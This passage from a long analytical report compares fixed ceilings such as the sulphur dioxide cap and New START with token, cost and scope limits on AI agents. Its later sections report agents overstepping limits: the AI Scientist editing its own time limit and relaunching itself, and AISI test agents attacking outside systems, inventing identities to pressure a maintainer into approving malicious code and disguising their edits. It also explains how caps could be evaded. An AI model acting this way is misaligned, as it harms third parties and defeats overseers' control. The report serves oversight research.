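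Anyone could look up the contracts that agencies used to hire contractors in place of civil servants, but it was hard to work out a headcount from them. Congress could learn the size of the NSC staff more easily, if its members chose to ask. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley told NOTUS that he didn't know the number, adding, "I could call around and ask, but I just don't."

In the Contra case, Congress asked about North's work and got false answers. After newspapers reported on the work in August 1985, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, assured the House Intelligence Committee that the story was untrue. Its chairman, Lee Hamilton, said he would take McFarlane at his word and dropped the inquiry. The operation lasted another year, until Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of Secord's planes and captured an American crew member. A Lebanese publication exposed the missile sales a month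 later.

The punishments were light. Walsh charged North, Secord, Hakim and McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, with conspiring to support the war in defiance of Congress, but the court dismissed that charge because the administration refused to declassify evidence North needed for his defence. Juries convicted North and Poindexter of other crimes, including obstructing Congress, but appeals courts reversed both verdicts. If the Boland Amendment had named the NSC, officials could not have claimed it did not cover them, but Hamilton's committee would still have had to find out what North was doing.

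## Which fixed ceilings have held, and why?

Congress holds hearings about ceilings that someone has evaded, but seldom about ones that everyone obeys, so the best-documented ceilings fail more often than ceilings in general. Suppose people evade 20 of 100 ceilings, and investigators write up 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80. A reader of those 14 reports may conclude that 71% of ceilings fail, rather than 20%.

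The American cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants and the New START treaty's limits on American and Russian nuclear forces both have strong records of compliance. Two successes are too few to show how often ceilings hold, but they can suggest why some do.

### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

Burning coal produces sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and falls as acid rain. Rules from the 1970s limited how much of the gas there could be in the air around a power plant. According to Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, electricity companies complied by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The chimneys made the local air cleaner mostly by spreading the gas more widely, so that it came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

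In 1990, amendments to the Clean Air Act limited the total tonnage of sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit, so a taller chimney no longer helped. The government gave each plant a number of allowances, each covering one ton. After the end of each year, a plant had to hold at least as many allowances as the tons it had emitted. A plant that was short could buy allowances from another plant, and one with spare allowances could sell them or save them for later. The rules covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired units from 1995, and from 2000 about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuelled generator in the continental United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme, and its *Progress Report* gives a final cap of 8.95 million tons a year, set in 2010, which is about half of what power plants emitted in 1980.

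Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes $2,000 for every excess ton, adjusted for inflation. For 2026, the fine is $5,200 a ton (Federal Register, 2025). It is due "without demand", so no official has to decide to impose it. The plant also has to make up the excess the following year.

The public price of an allowance measures the cap's shadow price, which is how much total compliance costs would fall if the cap were one ton higher. At the government's 2004 auction, an allowance cost $273. A plant that was 1,000 tons short could buy allowances for $273,000, or pay at least $2 million in fines and still have to make up the 1,000 tons. Even when the price peaked at just over $1,200 in 2005, buying allowances cost less than breaking the rule.

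A fine deters only if somebody notices the breach. Instruments in the chimneys measure emissions continuously, but each plant's owner installs and runs them, and so has a chance to cheat. To limit this, the law has EPA assume that a plant ran without any pollution controls for the whole period if data are missing and the owner can't account for the gap, so an owner gains nothing by switching off the instruments. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports, for example, that recorded emissions at the Limestone plant in Texas rose from about 4,500 tons in 2024 to some 17,000 in 2025. The owner blames a broken monitoring system and says that the rules for missing data made the plant report more than it emitted.

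Schmalensee and Stavins put compliance at nearly 100%. The table compares emissions with the final cap, using their figures up to 2010 and one from EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023).

| Year | Sulphur dioxide, million tons | Compared with 8.95 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 15.9 | 78% above |
| 2004 | 10.2 | 14% above |
| 2010 | 5.1 | 43% below |
| 2021 | 0.94 | 90% below |

The 2004 figure was within the rules because many plants had cut their emissions early and saved the spare allowances, which they could use in later years. The cap therefore limited total emissions over many years more strictly than emissions in any single year. Emissions first came down to 8.95 million tons in 2007.

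### How much of the fall was due to the cap?

Emissions from the plants in the programme were already falling between 1985 and 1993, before it began. The government had stopped setting railway freight rates, and the average cost of carrying coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants switched to this coal just to save money, and their emissions fell because it was low in sulphur. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to cheaper rail transport and two-thirds to the programme.

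So the cap did limit emissions in practice, though less than the raw figures suggest. Between 1990 and 2004, emissions fell by 36% while coal-fired electricity generation rose by 25%. The companies could keep selling power, and most had a fairly cheap way to comply. Among the first 263 units, just over half mainly switched or blended their coal, which accounted for 59% of the reductions. About a tenth installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, and these accounted for another 28%.

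Most of the programme's benefits came from cleaner air saving lives, which was not what Congress had in mind. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion in benefits a year, over 95% of them from better health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

The cap matters much less now. Congress hadn't given EPA the power to tighten it in response to new evidence of the health benefits, so the government used other rules, some of which limited emissions state by state. Plants that had to make deeper cuts under those rules no longer needed the allowances, and by 2012 an allowance cost 56 cents. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* attributes the long-term fall of over 95% to the programme, later regulations and a changing energy industry. Reilly reports that sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose by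 18% in 2025, to 705,000 tons. The cap would allow more than twelve times as much, so full compliance today doesn't show that it restrains anyone.

### New START

New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, limited long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect in February 2011 and gave each country seven years to get down to:

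- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

The last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers for a sudden build-up. Both countries met all three limits by the 5 February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018).

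Under New START, each side could check the other's claims. They exchanged lists of their weapons, marked each missile and bomber with a unique identifier, and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Each country could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors at a missile or submarine base could pick one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them.

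Warheads on bombers were harder to count because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on board, so inspectors would have found none. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although a full load is 16 to 20. A country with 1,400 warheads on missiles and 300 weapons for its 30 bombers would therefore declare 1,430 instead of 1,700, and could add 120 warheads to its missiles and still comply. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued on these grounds that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all.

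The negotiators also left a good deal out of the treaty on purpose. It didn't limit warheads in storage, so a country could comply by taking warheads off its missiles and storing them. It monitored spare missiles but didn't limit their number. It didn't cover shorter-range nuclear weapons. If one side thought the other was developing a new kind of long-range weapon, it could only raise the matter in a joint commission. In 2018 Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, one of several new systems discussed in *Правила Судного дня*, a history of arms control by the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

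Working through another country was harder. The treaty banned both sides from giving these weapons to third parties or basing them abroad, with an exception for existing cooperation such as America's with Britain. But it didn't count weapons that allies owned, and Russia now wants any wider agreement to include Britain and France.

Checks on compliance with New START ended three years before the treaty did. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, but said it would keep to the main limits. With no inspections or data exchanges, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether Russia was doing so. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. The evidence of compliance in those last three years is therefore much weaker.

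New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but got no answer. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), written when those six months were up, said there were no informal agreements and no talks. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told the newspaper there was no information that the United States had exceeded the old limits, but plenty of evidence that it was preparing to expand its arsenal.

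This makes it hard to say how much New START was still limiting either country by the end. Perhaps neither wanted many more deployed warheads, or perhaps six months is too short to add them. The treaty did give each side years of reliable information about the other's forces, which was valuable even if the numbers would have been much the same without the treaty.

### Five conditions

The ceilings that failed and the two that held suggest five conditions that help a ceiling to hold.

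| Condition | Sulphur dioxide cap | New START |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Yes, tons of gas | Yes for missiles, but only by convention for bombers' weapons |
| Few substitutes | Yes | Partly: stored warheads, shorter-range weapons and new kinds of weapon |
| A counting rule that covers intermediaries | Yes, nearly every plant | Mostly, but not allies' own weapons |
| A check the limited party does not control | Partly: owners run the instruments under EPA's rules | Yes, until the inspections stopped |
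| A cost for breach | An automatic fine, and the excess to make up | The other side could leave the treaty and build more |

Substitutes are much less of a problem when a ceiling counts the harm itself than when it counts something that goes into producing the harm. The sulphur cap had few substitutes because plants could not emit the same amount of sulphur dioxide without using up the same number of allowances. They could buy different coal, but a plant that did this to save allowances emitted less sulphur dioxide, which was what Congress wanted. If Congress had capped tons of coal instead, a plant could have complied by burning a smaller amount of higher-sulphur coal. Ceilings on soldiers, civil servants and tokens also count inputs rather than harms.

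The sulphur cap's wide coverage mattered because a company could shut its dirtiest plant and buy electricity from a neighbour, but the neighbour needed allowances too. The Contra programme shows how much a limit depends on independent checks, since Congress had little information beyond the assurances of the officials running it.

Two cases can't show that all five conditions are necessary, and neither ceiling fully met them all. The limit on trainers in El Salvador didn't either, yet it partly succeeded, even though the embassy devised most of its own counting rule. Both ceilings may also have held simply because they were easy to obey. Complying with the sulphur cap cost far less than forecast, and the nuclear powers could put their surplus warheads in storage. The same fines and inspections might not have been enough for a limit that parties had more to gain by exceeding.

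### How far does this carry over to AI agents?

Some of this carries over well to AI agents. Tokens and money are at least as easy to measure as sulphur dioxide, provided the agent can't alter the meter. A harness could also use the rule for missing data. If the record of an agent's spending has a ten-minute gap, the harness could charge the agent for ten minutes at the highest possible rate. A harness can also count a subagent from the moment it starts, just as New START counted a new missile from the moment it left the factory.

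However, power plants and missiles take years to build and are hard to hide, and neither can copy itself. EPA could settle accounts just once a year because the number of generating units, about 3,200, would barely change in that time. An agent might start hundreds of subagents in an hour. If it can rent a server outside its harness and start them there, the harness won't count them, just as inspectors couldn't have counted missiles from a factory they didn't know about.

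Fines are poorly suited to AI agents. An electricity company wants to keep its money, but an agent may have none of its own. The company can also make up for an excess ton by emitting one ton less the next year, whereas an agent can't restore a deleted database by deleting less later. Developers can penalise breaches in training, but that doesn't help anyone who has already lost data. Unlike EPA, they can also have the harness refuse an action before it happens.

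The United States and Russia had also agreed to New START. Each accepted limits because the other did, and each could withdraw on three months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. An agent doesn't agree to a ceiling in exchange for anything, so a developer can't count on it to see any advantage in staying within one. However, a cap in a harness doesn't need the agent's agreement, whereas the treaty's limits lapsed when the two governments failed to agree on a successor.

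## Do software caps on tokens, money, time and tool calls hold?

A cap in a harness works only if the harness stops the agent in time. Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no budget, no stopping rule and no live record of costs, so the team learned of the loop from a $47,000 bill.

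### How a harness enforces a budget

A harness enforces a budget by metering what the agent has used, comparing the total with the cap, and allowing or refusing the next action. After a refusal, it can end the run, pause it until a person raises the cap, or allow the agent only to hand in its finished work.

Ye and Tan call this hard enforcement, as opposed to soft enforcement, which only tells the model how much budget remains. They cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a budget stated in the prompt, especially when it was tight.

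Hard enforcement can also let spending past the cap, if the harness learns the cost of an action too late.

| Resource | When the harness knows the cost | Can one action pass the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Before the call, since each counts as one | No |
| Time | While the action runs | No, if the harness can interrupt it |
| Tokens | Usually only after the model has responded | Yes |
| Money spent on tokens | Usually only after the model has responded | Yes |

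A harness can enforce a budget of ten tool calls by refusing the eleventh. Tokens are harder to cap because nobody knows exactly how long a response will be until the model finishes it. If the harness checks the token total only between model calls, a response can exceed the cap before the harness blocks the next call.

This happened in one of Ye and Tan's experiments, in which three agents researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. In one of the 50 runs, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness halted it. Ye and Tan present this as evidence that enforcement works, but the harness stopped the agent only after it had exceeded its budget by 40%. They still report no violations of their conservation laws, because the experiment applied those laws to the budgets that agents handed out, not to what each agent used.

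### How far spending can pass the cap

The possible overrun grows with the number of agents running at once. Suppose 20 subagents share a budget of 1,000,000 tokens. Each can have one call under way at a time, and a call can use up to 32,000 tokens. The harness allows a call whenever the total so far is below the cap. When the total stands at 999,999, all 20 subagents check it, all 20 pass, and each starts a call. If every call uses the full 32,000, the total reaches

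999,999 + 20 × 32,000 = 1,639,999,

which is almost 640,000 over the cap. A single agent could have gone over by at most 31,999.

Giving each subagent its own share of 50,000 doesn't help, because each can overrun its share by 31,999. The harness could instead refuse new calls once the total reaches 360,000. This would keep the total under a million even in the worst case, but it would leave most of the budget unused whenever calls were short.

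Overruns this large require bad luck, and they will be much smaller if the harness keeps calls short. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget of 128,000 tokens for tasks that needed at least 30 tool calls. Of 408 runs, 389 went over budget, but the average run used 130,468 tokens, about 2% over.

### Reserving tokens before each call

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe a harness that sets tokens aside before each call. It can count the tokens in a request before sending it, and it can set a maximum length for the response. The most that a call can use is therefore

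*q* = *I* + *O*max,

where *I* is the length of the request, plus a small margin for counting errors, and *O*max is the longest response allowed. The harness reserves *q* tokens before it sends the request. If the budget can't cover *q*, the call doesn't start. When the call ends, the harness records what it actually used and returns the rest to the budget.

At every moment, the cap *H* equals the sum of three amounts:

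*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*.

*S* is the number of tokens the agents have spent, *P* is the number the harness has reserved for calls in progress, and *A* is the number still available. A call only moves tokens between these amounts and never uses more than its reservation, so *S* can't exceed *H*.

Suppose the 20 subagents share a remaining balance of 100,000 tokens, and each asks to start a call that could use 32,000. Three reserve 96,000 in total, leaving 4,000, so the other 17 have to wait. If the first call uses 10,000, the harness returns the other 22,000, which raises the balance to 26,000, still too little for a fourth call. If the second call also uses 10,000, the balance rises to 48,000 and a fourth subagent can start. The harness has to check the balance and make the reservation in a single step, or two subagents could claim the same tokens.

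Reserving tokens for each call means an agent needs a larger budget than it will use. Suppose a job makes three calls in a row, each of which reserves 30,000 tokens and uses 10,000. The job uses 30,000 tokens in total but needs a budget of 50,000, because the third call has to reserve 30,000 after the first two have used 20,000. A run can also end with too few tokens left for another call.

Chen and colleagues designed their harness to withstand attacks. Somebody who controls a document or tool that the agent uses can waste the agent's tokens with useless text or repeated errors. They cite a study in which such attacks made a query cost up to 658 times as much. Their harness therefore gives each subtask a budget only once, and an agent can't get a new one by retrying, restarting or changing its name. Interrupted subtasks draw on a separate recovery pool that nobody can refill. If the pool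 is 10% of a million-token cap, all the recovery attempts in the run share 100,000 tokens. An attacker can still make the job fail by using up its budget, but can't make it use more tokens than the cap allows.

The guarantee holds only if every call goes through the harness, the harness counts requests correctly, and the company serving the model enforces the maximum response length. If a call still uses more than its reservation, the harness ends the run, but the guarantee has already failed. Chen and colleagues report that in their experiments the system kept total token use within bounds and preserved performance on ordinary tasks, as long as the trusted parts worked as intended.

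### When the agent can edit the limit

Careful accounting doesn't help if the agent can change the limit. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had this problem in 2024 with The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas for machine-learning research, writes code to test them and drafts papers on the results. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit, which was set in code it could edit, instead of making the experiments run faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person intervened.

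The system's job included fixing code that failed to finish, and one way to do that is to give the code more time. Sakana AI concluded that anyone running the system should strictly isolate it from the rest of the computer.

Later systems prevent the agent from changing its usage record or its limits. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the agent can plan its work freely within a subtask, but it can't alter the spending record, the budgets or the list of budgeted subtasks. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command line, a graphics processor, internet access and the freedom to install software. The agents could check how many tokens they had left, but the harness controlled when they stopped, and it ended 21 of 60 runs at the token cap.

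These studies don't show how often a current agent would lengthen its own limit if it could, because none of them made the limit editable to test this.

### Does showing the agent its balance help?

An agent can stay within a cap and still waste most of what the cap allows. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent had a hard cap on the number of times it could use each tool. After every tool call, some agents also saw how many calls they had left, with brief advice on how to use them at different budget levels. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on the BrowseComp question set.

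| Cap per tool | Balance shown? | Correct answers | Average searches | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 hardly changed how much the agent searched. It usually stopped after about 14 searches because it thought it had an answer or was stuck, so a cap of 100 restrained it very little. With the balance and the advice, the agent needed only a tenth of the allowance to do about as well as it did without them, and it answered 14.6% correctly with a cap of 100.

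These differences are small, and the scores vary by about a percentage point between repeated runs. But accuracy rose for all three models that Liu and colleagues tested, on all three sets of web questions. When the cap was 10, showing the agent its balance also raised its spending from 5.2 to 6.8 cents a question. So telling an agent about its budget doesn't always save money, and can lead it to use an allowance it would otherwise have left untouched.

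Soft enforcement may also explain much of the saving that Ye and Tan report. In their coding experiment, one agent wrote programs and another tested them. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision, and regular updates on their usage. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461 with the contract, the 90% reduction that Ye and Tan emphasise. But 3,461 is only 7% of 50,000, so the token cap can't have stopped many of these runs. The lower limit on rounds and the usage updates probably account for most of the saving.

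The share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0% to 52.9%. Ye and Tan note that this difference isn't statistically significant, but with 70 problems the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

### Spending one budget on several problems

An agent with several jobs also has to decide how to divide its budget among them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *R³-Bench* with contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. In each contest, three problems were easy, two were medium and one was hard, but the models didn't know which was which. In one version, each model had no tools and a single budget of output tokens for all six problems. In the other, it could run commands and had a single budget of actions. Each budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a budget.

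To judge how well a model divided its budget, Wang and colleagues first ran it on each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. This gave them an estimated chance of success for every problem at every level. They then calculated the best possible division of the contest budget. If *q*ₚ(*ℓ*) is the chance of solving problem *p* with budget level *ℓ*, and *b*(*ℓ*) is what that level costs, the best division picks one level *ℓ*ₚ for each problem to

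maximise Σₚ *q*ₚ(*ℓ*ₚ), subject to Σₚ *b*(*ℓ*ₚ) ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the budget for the whole contest. The choices include spending nothing on a problem.

They compared this benchmark with the scores of six leading models in 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and version. The models fell short of it in 71 and equalled it in one. Without tools, the average shortfall was 1.16 problems out of six. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.38 programming problems per contest on the smaller token budget, when the best division of that budget would have given it 3.12.

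This benchmark is demanding because it uses knowledge that a model doesn't have during the contest. It also probably exaggerates the shortfall a little, since the levels that looked best in five trials will sometimes just have been lucky. But a much simpler comparison also shows a shortfall. On the larger token budget, at least three of the six models would have done better by splitting their tokens equally between the six problems. This comparison slightly favors the equal split, since it counts a problem as solved if any of the separate runs solved it within an equal share of the tokens.

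The models tended to use tokens according to the order of the problems rather than their difficulty. On the smaller token budget, they used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, depending on the model, although the order was random. In every case, models did worse on the sixth problem than on the first.

In the version with tools, models with the smaller budget often ran out because they had spent it on other problems. With the larger budget, they more often gave up on a problem they could have finished. Wang and colleagues had three of the models attempt every problem once before spending a second action on any. This raised all three models' programming scores, probably because tests quickly show whether a program works, but it sometimes made results worse in mathematics and abstract reasoning.

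### When the budget runs out

Some agents use up their budget before they produce the required answers. Of the 21 runs that the harness stopped in *Agent in a Bottle*, eight had not produced the required answer file. These agents had clear warnings and a tool for checking their balance. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that made thousands of calls to the model, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues avoid this outcome by letting an agent write down its answers after it has used up its actions, though it can't do any more computing to improve them.

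A cap can also stop an agent before it finishes its task. Xu and colleagues tested 21 combinations of a model and the service that runs it, on tasks with invented company records. Their harness capped each response at 1,024 tokens and each run at 128,000, and also limited tool calls and turns. Of 20,408 runs, 3,725 failed. In 91.5% of the failures, the agent hit a limit or could no longer finish within the limits, while 5.5% were wrong conclusions.

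The limits may not have caused all these failures, because an agent that is already failing will eventually reach some limit. Xu and colleagues tested this for the cap on each response. Agents in their study did worse when the harness showed them descriptions of 128 tools instead of eight. For the six combinations that most often hit the response cap, the longer list lowered the success rate by 43.7 percentage points. When they raised the cap from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, the loss shrank to 2.7 points. On some services a model's private reasoning counts toward the response cap, so a model could use up all 1,024 tokens before it chose a tool.

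This cap affected what the agents achieved mainly by cutting off work that would have succeeded. Judging whether a cap prevents waste therefore requires checking whether the runs it stops would have succeeded, as well as how many tokens it saves.

Tight time limits may also lower a model's success rate. Ye and Tan gave a model logic puzzles under different settings. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70% of them and ran out of time on 26%. With 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. Since they changed both the time limit and the amount of reasoning, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

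### What the meter misses

Even a well-enforced cap limits only what the harness counts. When Wang and colleagues gave models tools, they counted only commands that do computing. Each such command counts as one action however much computing it does, and writing a program to a file or reasoning in text doesn't count. An agent can therefore work out a solution, write a long program and run it while using only one action.

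Claude Opus 4.8 did very well under this rule. Of six olympiad-style mathematics problems, it solved an average of 4.46 with its smaller budget of one action and 4.85 with its larger budget of six. The rule was meant for studying how models divide a budget, and it worked for that, but it would be a poor way to limit what an agent can do.

A program can also reduce an agent's token use by making tool calls for it. In Xu and colleagues' tasks with 30 tool calls, the token cap had stopped nearly every run. They then wrote a simple program that followed each record to the next and made the calls itself, so the model made only about one call in 30. Average token use fell from 130,468 to 21,159 per run, and only three of the 408 runs went over the cap. The success rate rose by 96.6 percentage points.

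Xu and colleagues wrote this program themselves, for tasks in which each record showed where to look next. A cap on an agent's tokens would be even weaker if the agent could write such programs itself.

### Can agents build tools that run without them?

Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether agents can turn their abilities into programs that need little compute. They gave each agent one of three repetitive jobs, each with between 2.6 million and 5.6 million items: picking out facts from product listings, judging whether a product matched a customer's search, or estimating whether a language model had written a document. Each agent had ten hours and five million tokens, with output tokens counting double and repeated input counting at a tenth of the normal rate. That is fewer than two tokens per item even for the smallest job, so no agent could use its own model to read every item.

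The agents instead had to build tools that used fewer tokens, such as a set of rules, a small trained model or a combination of several methods. These tools almost never called the agent's own model, so running them used almost none of the token budget. Claude Opus 5 got the best results, and its scores (out of 1) on two of the jobs are below. The costs of answering directly are estimates based on 1,000 items.

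| Job | Model answers every item | Agent builds a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from product listings | 0.483 for $27,914 | 0.461 for $31.40 |
| Products that match a search | 0.609 for $17,273 | 0.499 for $26.28 |

On the first job, the tool kept about 95% of the model's score at roughly 1/889 of the cost. On the second, it kept about 82% at 1/657 of the cost.

Sonthalia and colleagues ran ten models as agents twice on each job. In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent did clearly worse than the same model answering directly. In 31 runs, the agent also did worse than a fixed procedure that used the same number of tokens to label examples and then trained a small model on them. One agent read the first 49 lines of a file, concluded that the job contained 49 items, and stopped with nearly all its budget unused.

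The token cap restrained some agents. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had reached the cap, this time without it. Opus 5's average score for recognising machine-written documents rose from 0.713 to 0.929, above its score when answering directly. But across all 60 runs, 47 results were still clearly below the direct ones. A lack of tokens was therefore only part of the problem, and an agent that was better at building tools could achieve more under the same cap.

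### What a token cap limits once the agent has a tool

The total token cost of a job with *N* items is

*C* = *C*build + *N* × *c*run,

where *C*build is what the agent spends on building the tool and *c*run is what the tool spends on the agent's model for each item. If the model answers every item itself, there is nothing to build, but *c*run is large, so a cap on tokens limits how many items it can handle. If a tool does the work, *c*run is close to zero, and the same cap limits only what the agent can spend on building the tool. In the product-matching job, direct answers cost about two-thirds of a cent each, so the tool had paid for itself after about 4,000 items out of 2.6 million. Running it on another million similar items would use almost no further tokens.

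In both of its runs on the product listings, Claude Sonnet 5 used a ready-made small language model to read all the items. The many tokens that model processed didn't count towards the budget, which covered only calls to Sonnet 5. Like the foreign pilots in Colombia, the small model fell outside the limit, although here the researchers had invited agents to use whatever worked. The two runs scored only 0.194 and 0.113, compared with 0.444 when Sonnet 5 answered directly.

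None of these agents was evading its cap. Sonthalia and colleagues asked them for an economical solution and made the budget too small for anything else, so the study is evidence of what agents can do, but not of what they would choose to do in an ordinary job. The jobs also suited this approach, since each involved answering the same question about every item. A simple program would be much harder to use for work in which every case is different, such as negotiating a contract. Still, a large job and a small budget can be enough for an agent to build such a program, even if it has no wish to escape its limit.

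If a token cap is meant to control the bill for the model, a cheap tool helps. If it is meant to limit how much an agent can do, the harness also has to count other things. The ten-hour limit and the single graphics processor in *Agent in a Bottle* covered the tools as well as the agents, because the tools had to finish their work before the run ended. A harness could also delete or switch off an agent's programs at the end of a run so that none keeps working afterwards.

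Another option is to cap results, as the sulphur programme did when it counted tons of gas instead of tons of coal. A company worried that an agent will send too many emails can set its mail server to accept at most 1,000 a day from the agent and anything the agent has built. The limit then holds even if the agent builds a program to write the messages, provided that neither can use another server.

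## Do AI agents stay within the scope they are given?

A budget limits how much an agent does, but not which systems and data it may use or which people it may contact. Keeping an agent within its scope requires telling it where the scope ends, building a barrier there, or both. In the tests and incidents that became public from July 2026, most agents stayed within their scope. But some of the most capable ones broke into other organisations' computers or tried to deceive strangers, often when they were stuck on a task.

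### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had agents attack a cyber range (a simulated computer network) and retrieve a piece of protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts, and in ten of these the agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, for a total of 19 such actions. This is one of the more useful counts because AISI reviewed every run, not only the bad ones.

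| Model | Runs | Runs that left the scope | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had stated the limit but not enforced it. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the task prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but didn't tell them what else they could use it for. It had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. AISI enforced only one barrier, which separated the agents from its own systems, and no agent tried to break through it.

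In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. This run accounted for seven of the 19 actions, according to Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

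The agents also sent strangers messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The ten runs were therefore not independent, so the rate of about one in five for Mythos 5 is less certain than it looks.

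None of the Mythos 5 runs that left the scope solved the challenge. Schneier attributes this to human vigilance, the defences of the platforms involved, and agents "simply running out of tokens". An ordinary token budget therefore helped contain agents that had ignored their scope. AISI noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

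Mistakes in the test explain some of the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving its scope. But in other runs, the agent left its scope even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI also can't tell when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day, and that some of the models' attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded.

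### Is GPT-6 Astra better behaved?

In September 2026 AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. The out-of-scope targets were simulated this time, so the agents couldn't harm anyone. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off.

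OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. The system card for Astra, a safety assessment published by OpenAI, describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that in one OpenAI test Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket objected that OpenAI's launch announcement had left out the less flattering independent findings.

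Both sets of results could be right. AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as its tendency to start them. Suppose both models began an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra completed 97% of its attempts but Sol only 21%. Their scores would be about 29% and 6%, even though both were equally likely to leave their scope. The tests also set different tasks, and a model may stay within its scope in one kind of work but not in another. AISI's measure is more relevant to the people whose software an agent attacks.

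Neither of AISI's tests shows how often agents leave their scope in ordinary use, where the classifiers are on and few users ask an agent to break into anything. In a test OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face attack, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran in ChatGPT's harness with its usual standing instructions, according to OpenAI's technical report on the attack. But ordinary use involves far more runs than a test. If one run in 100,000 left its scope, a company that handled ten million runs a day would still have 100 cases a day.

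### The attack on Hugging Face

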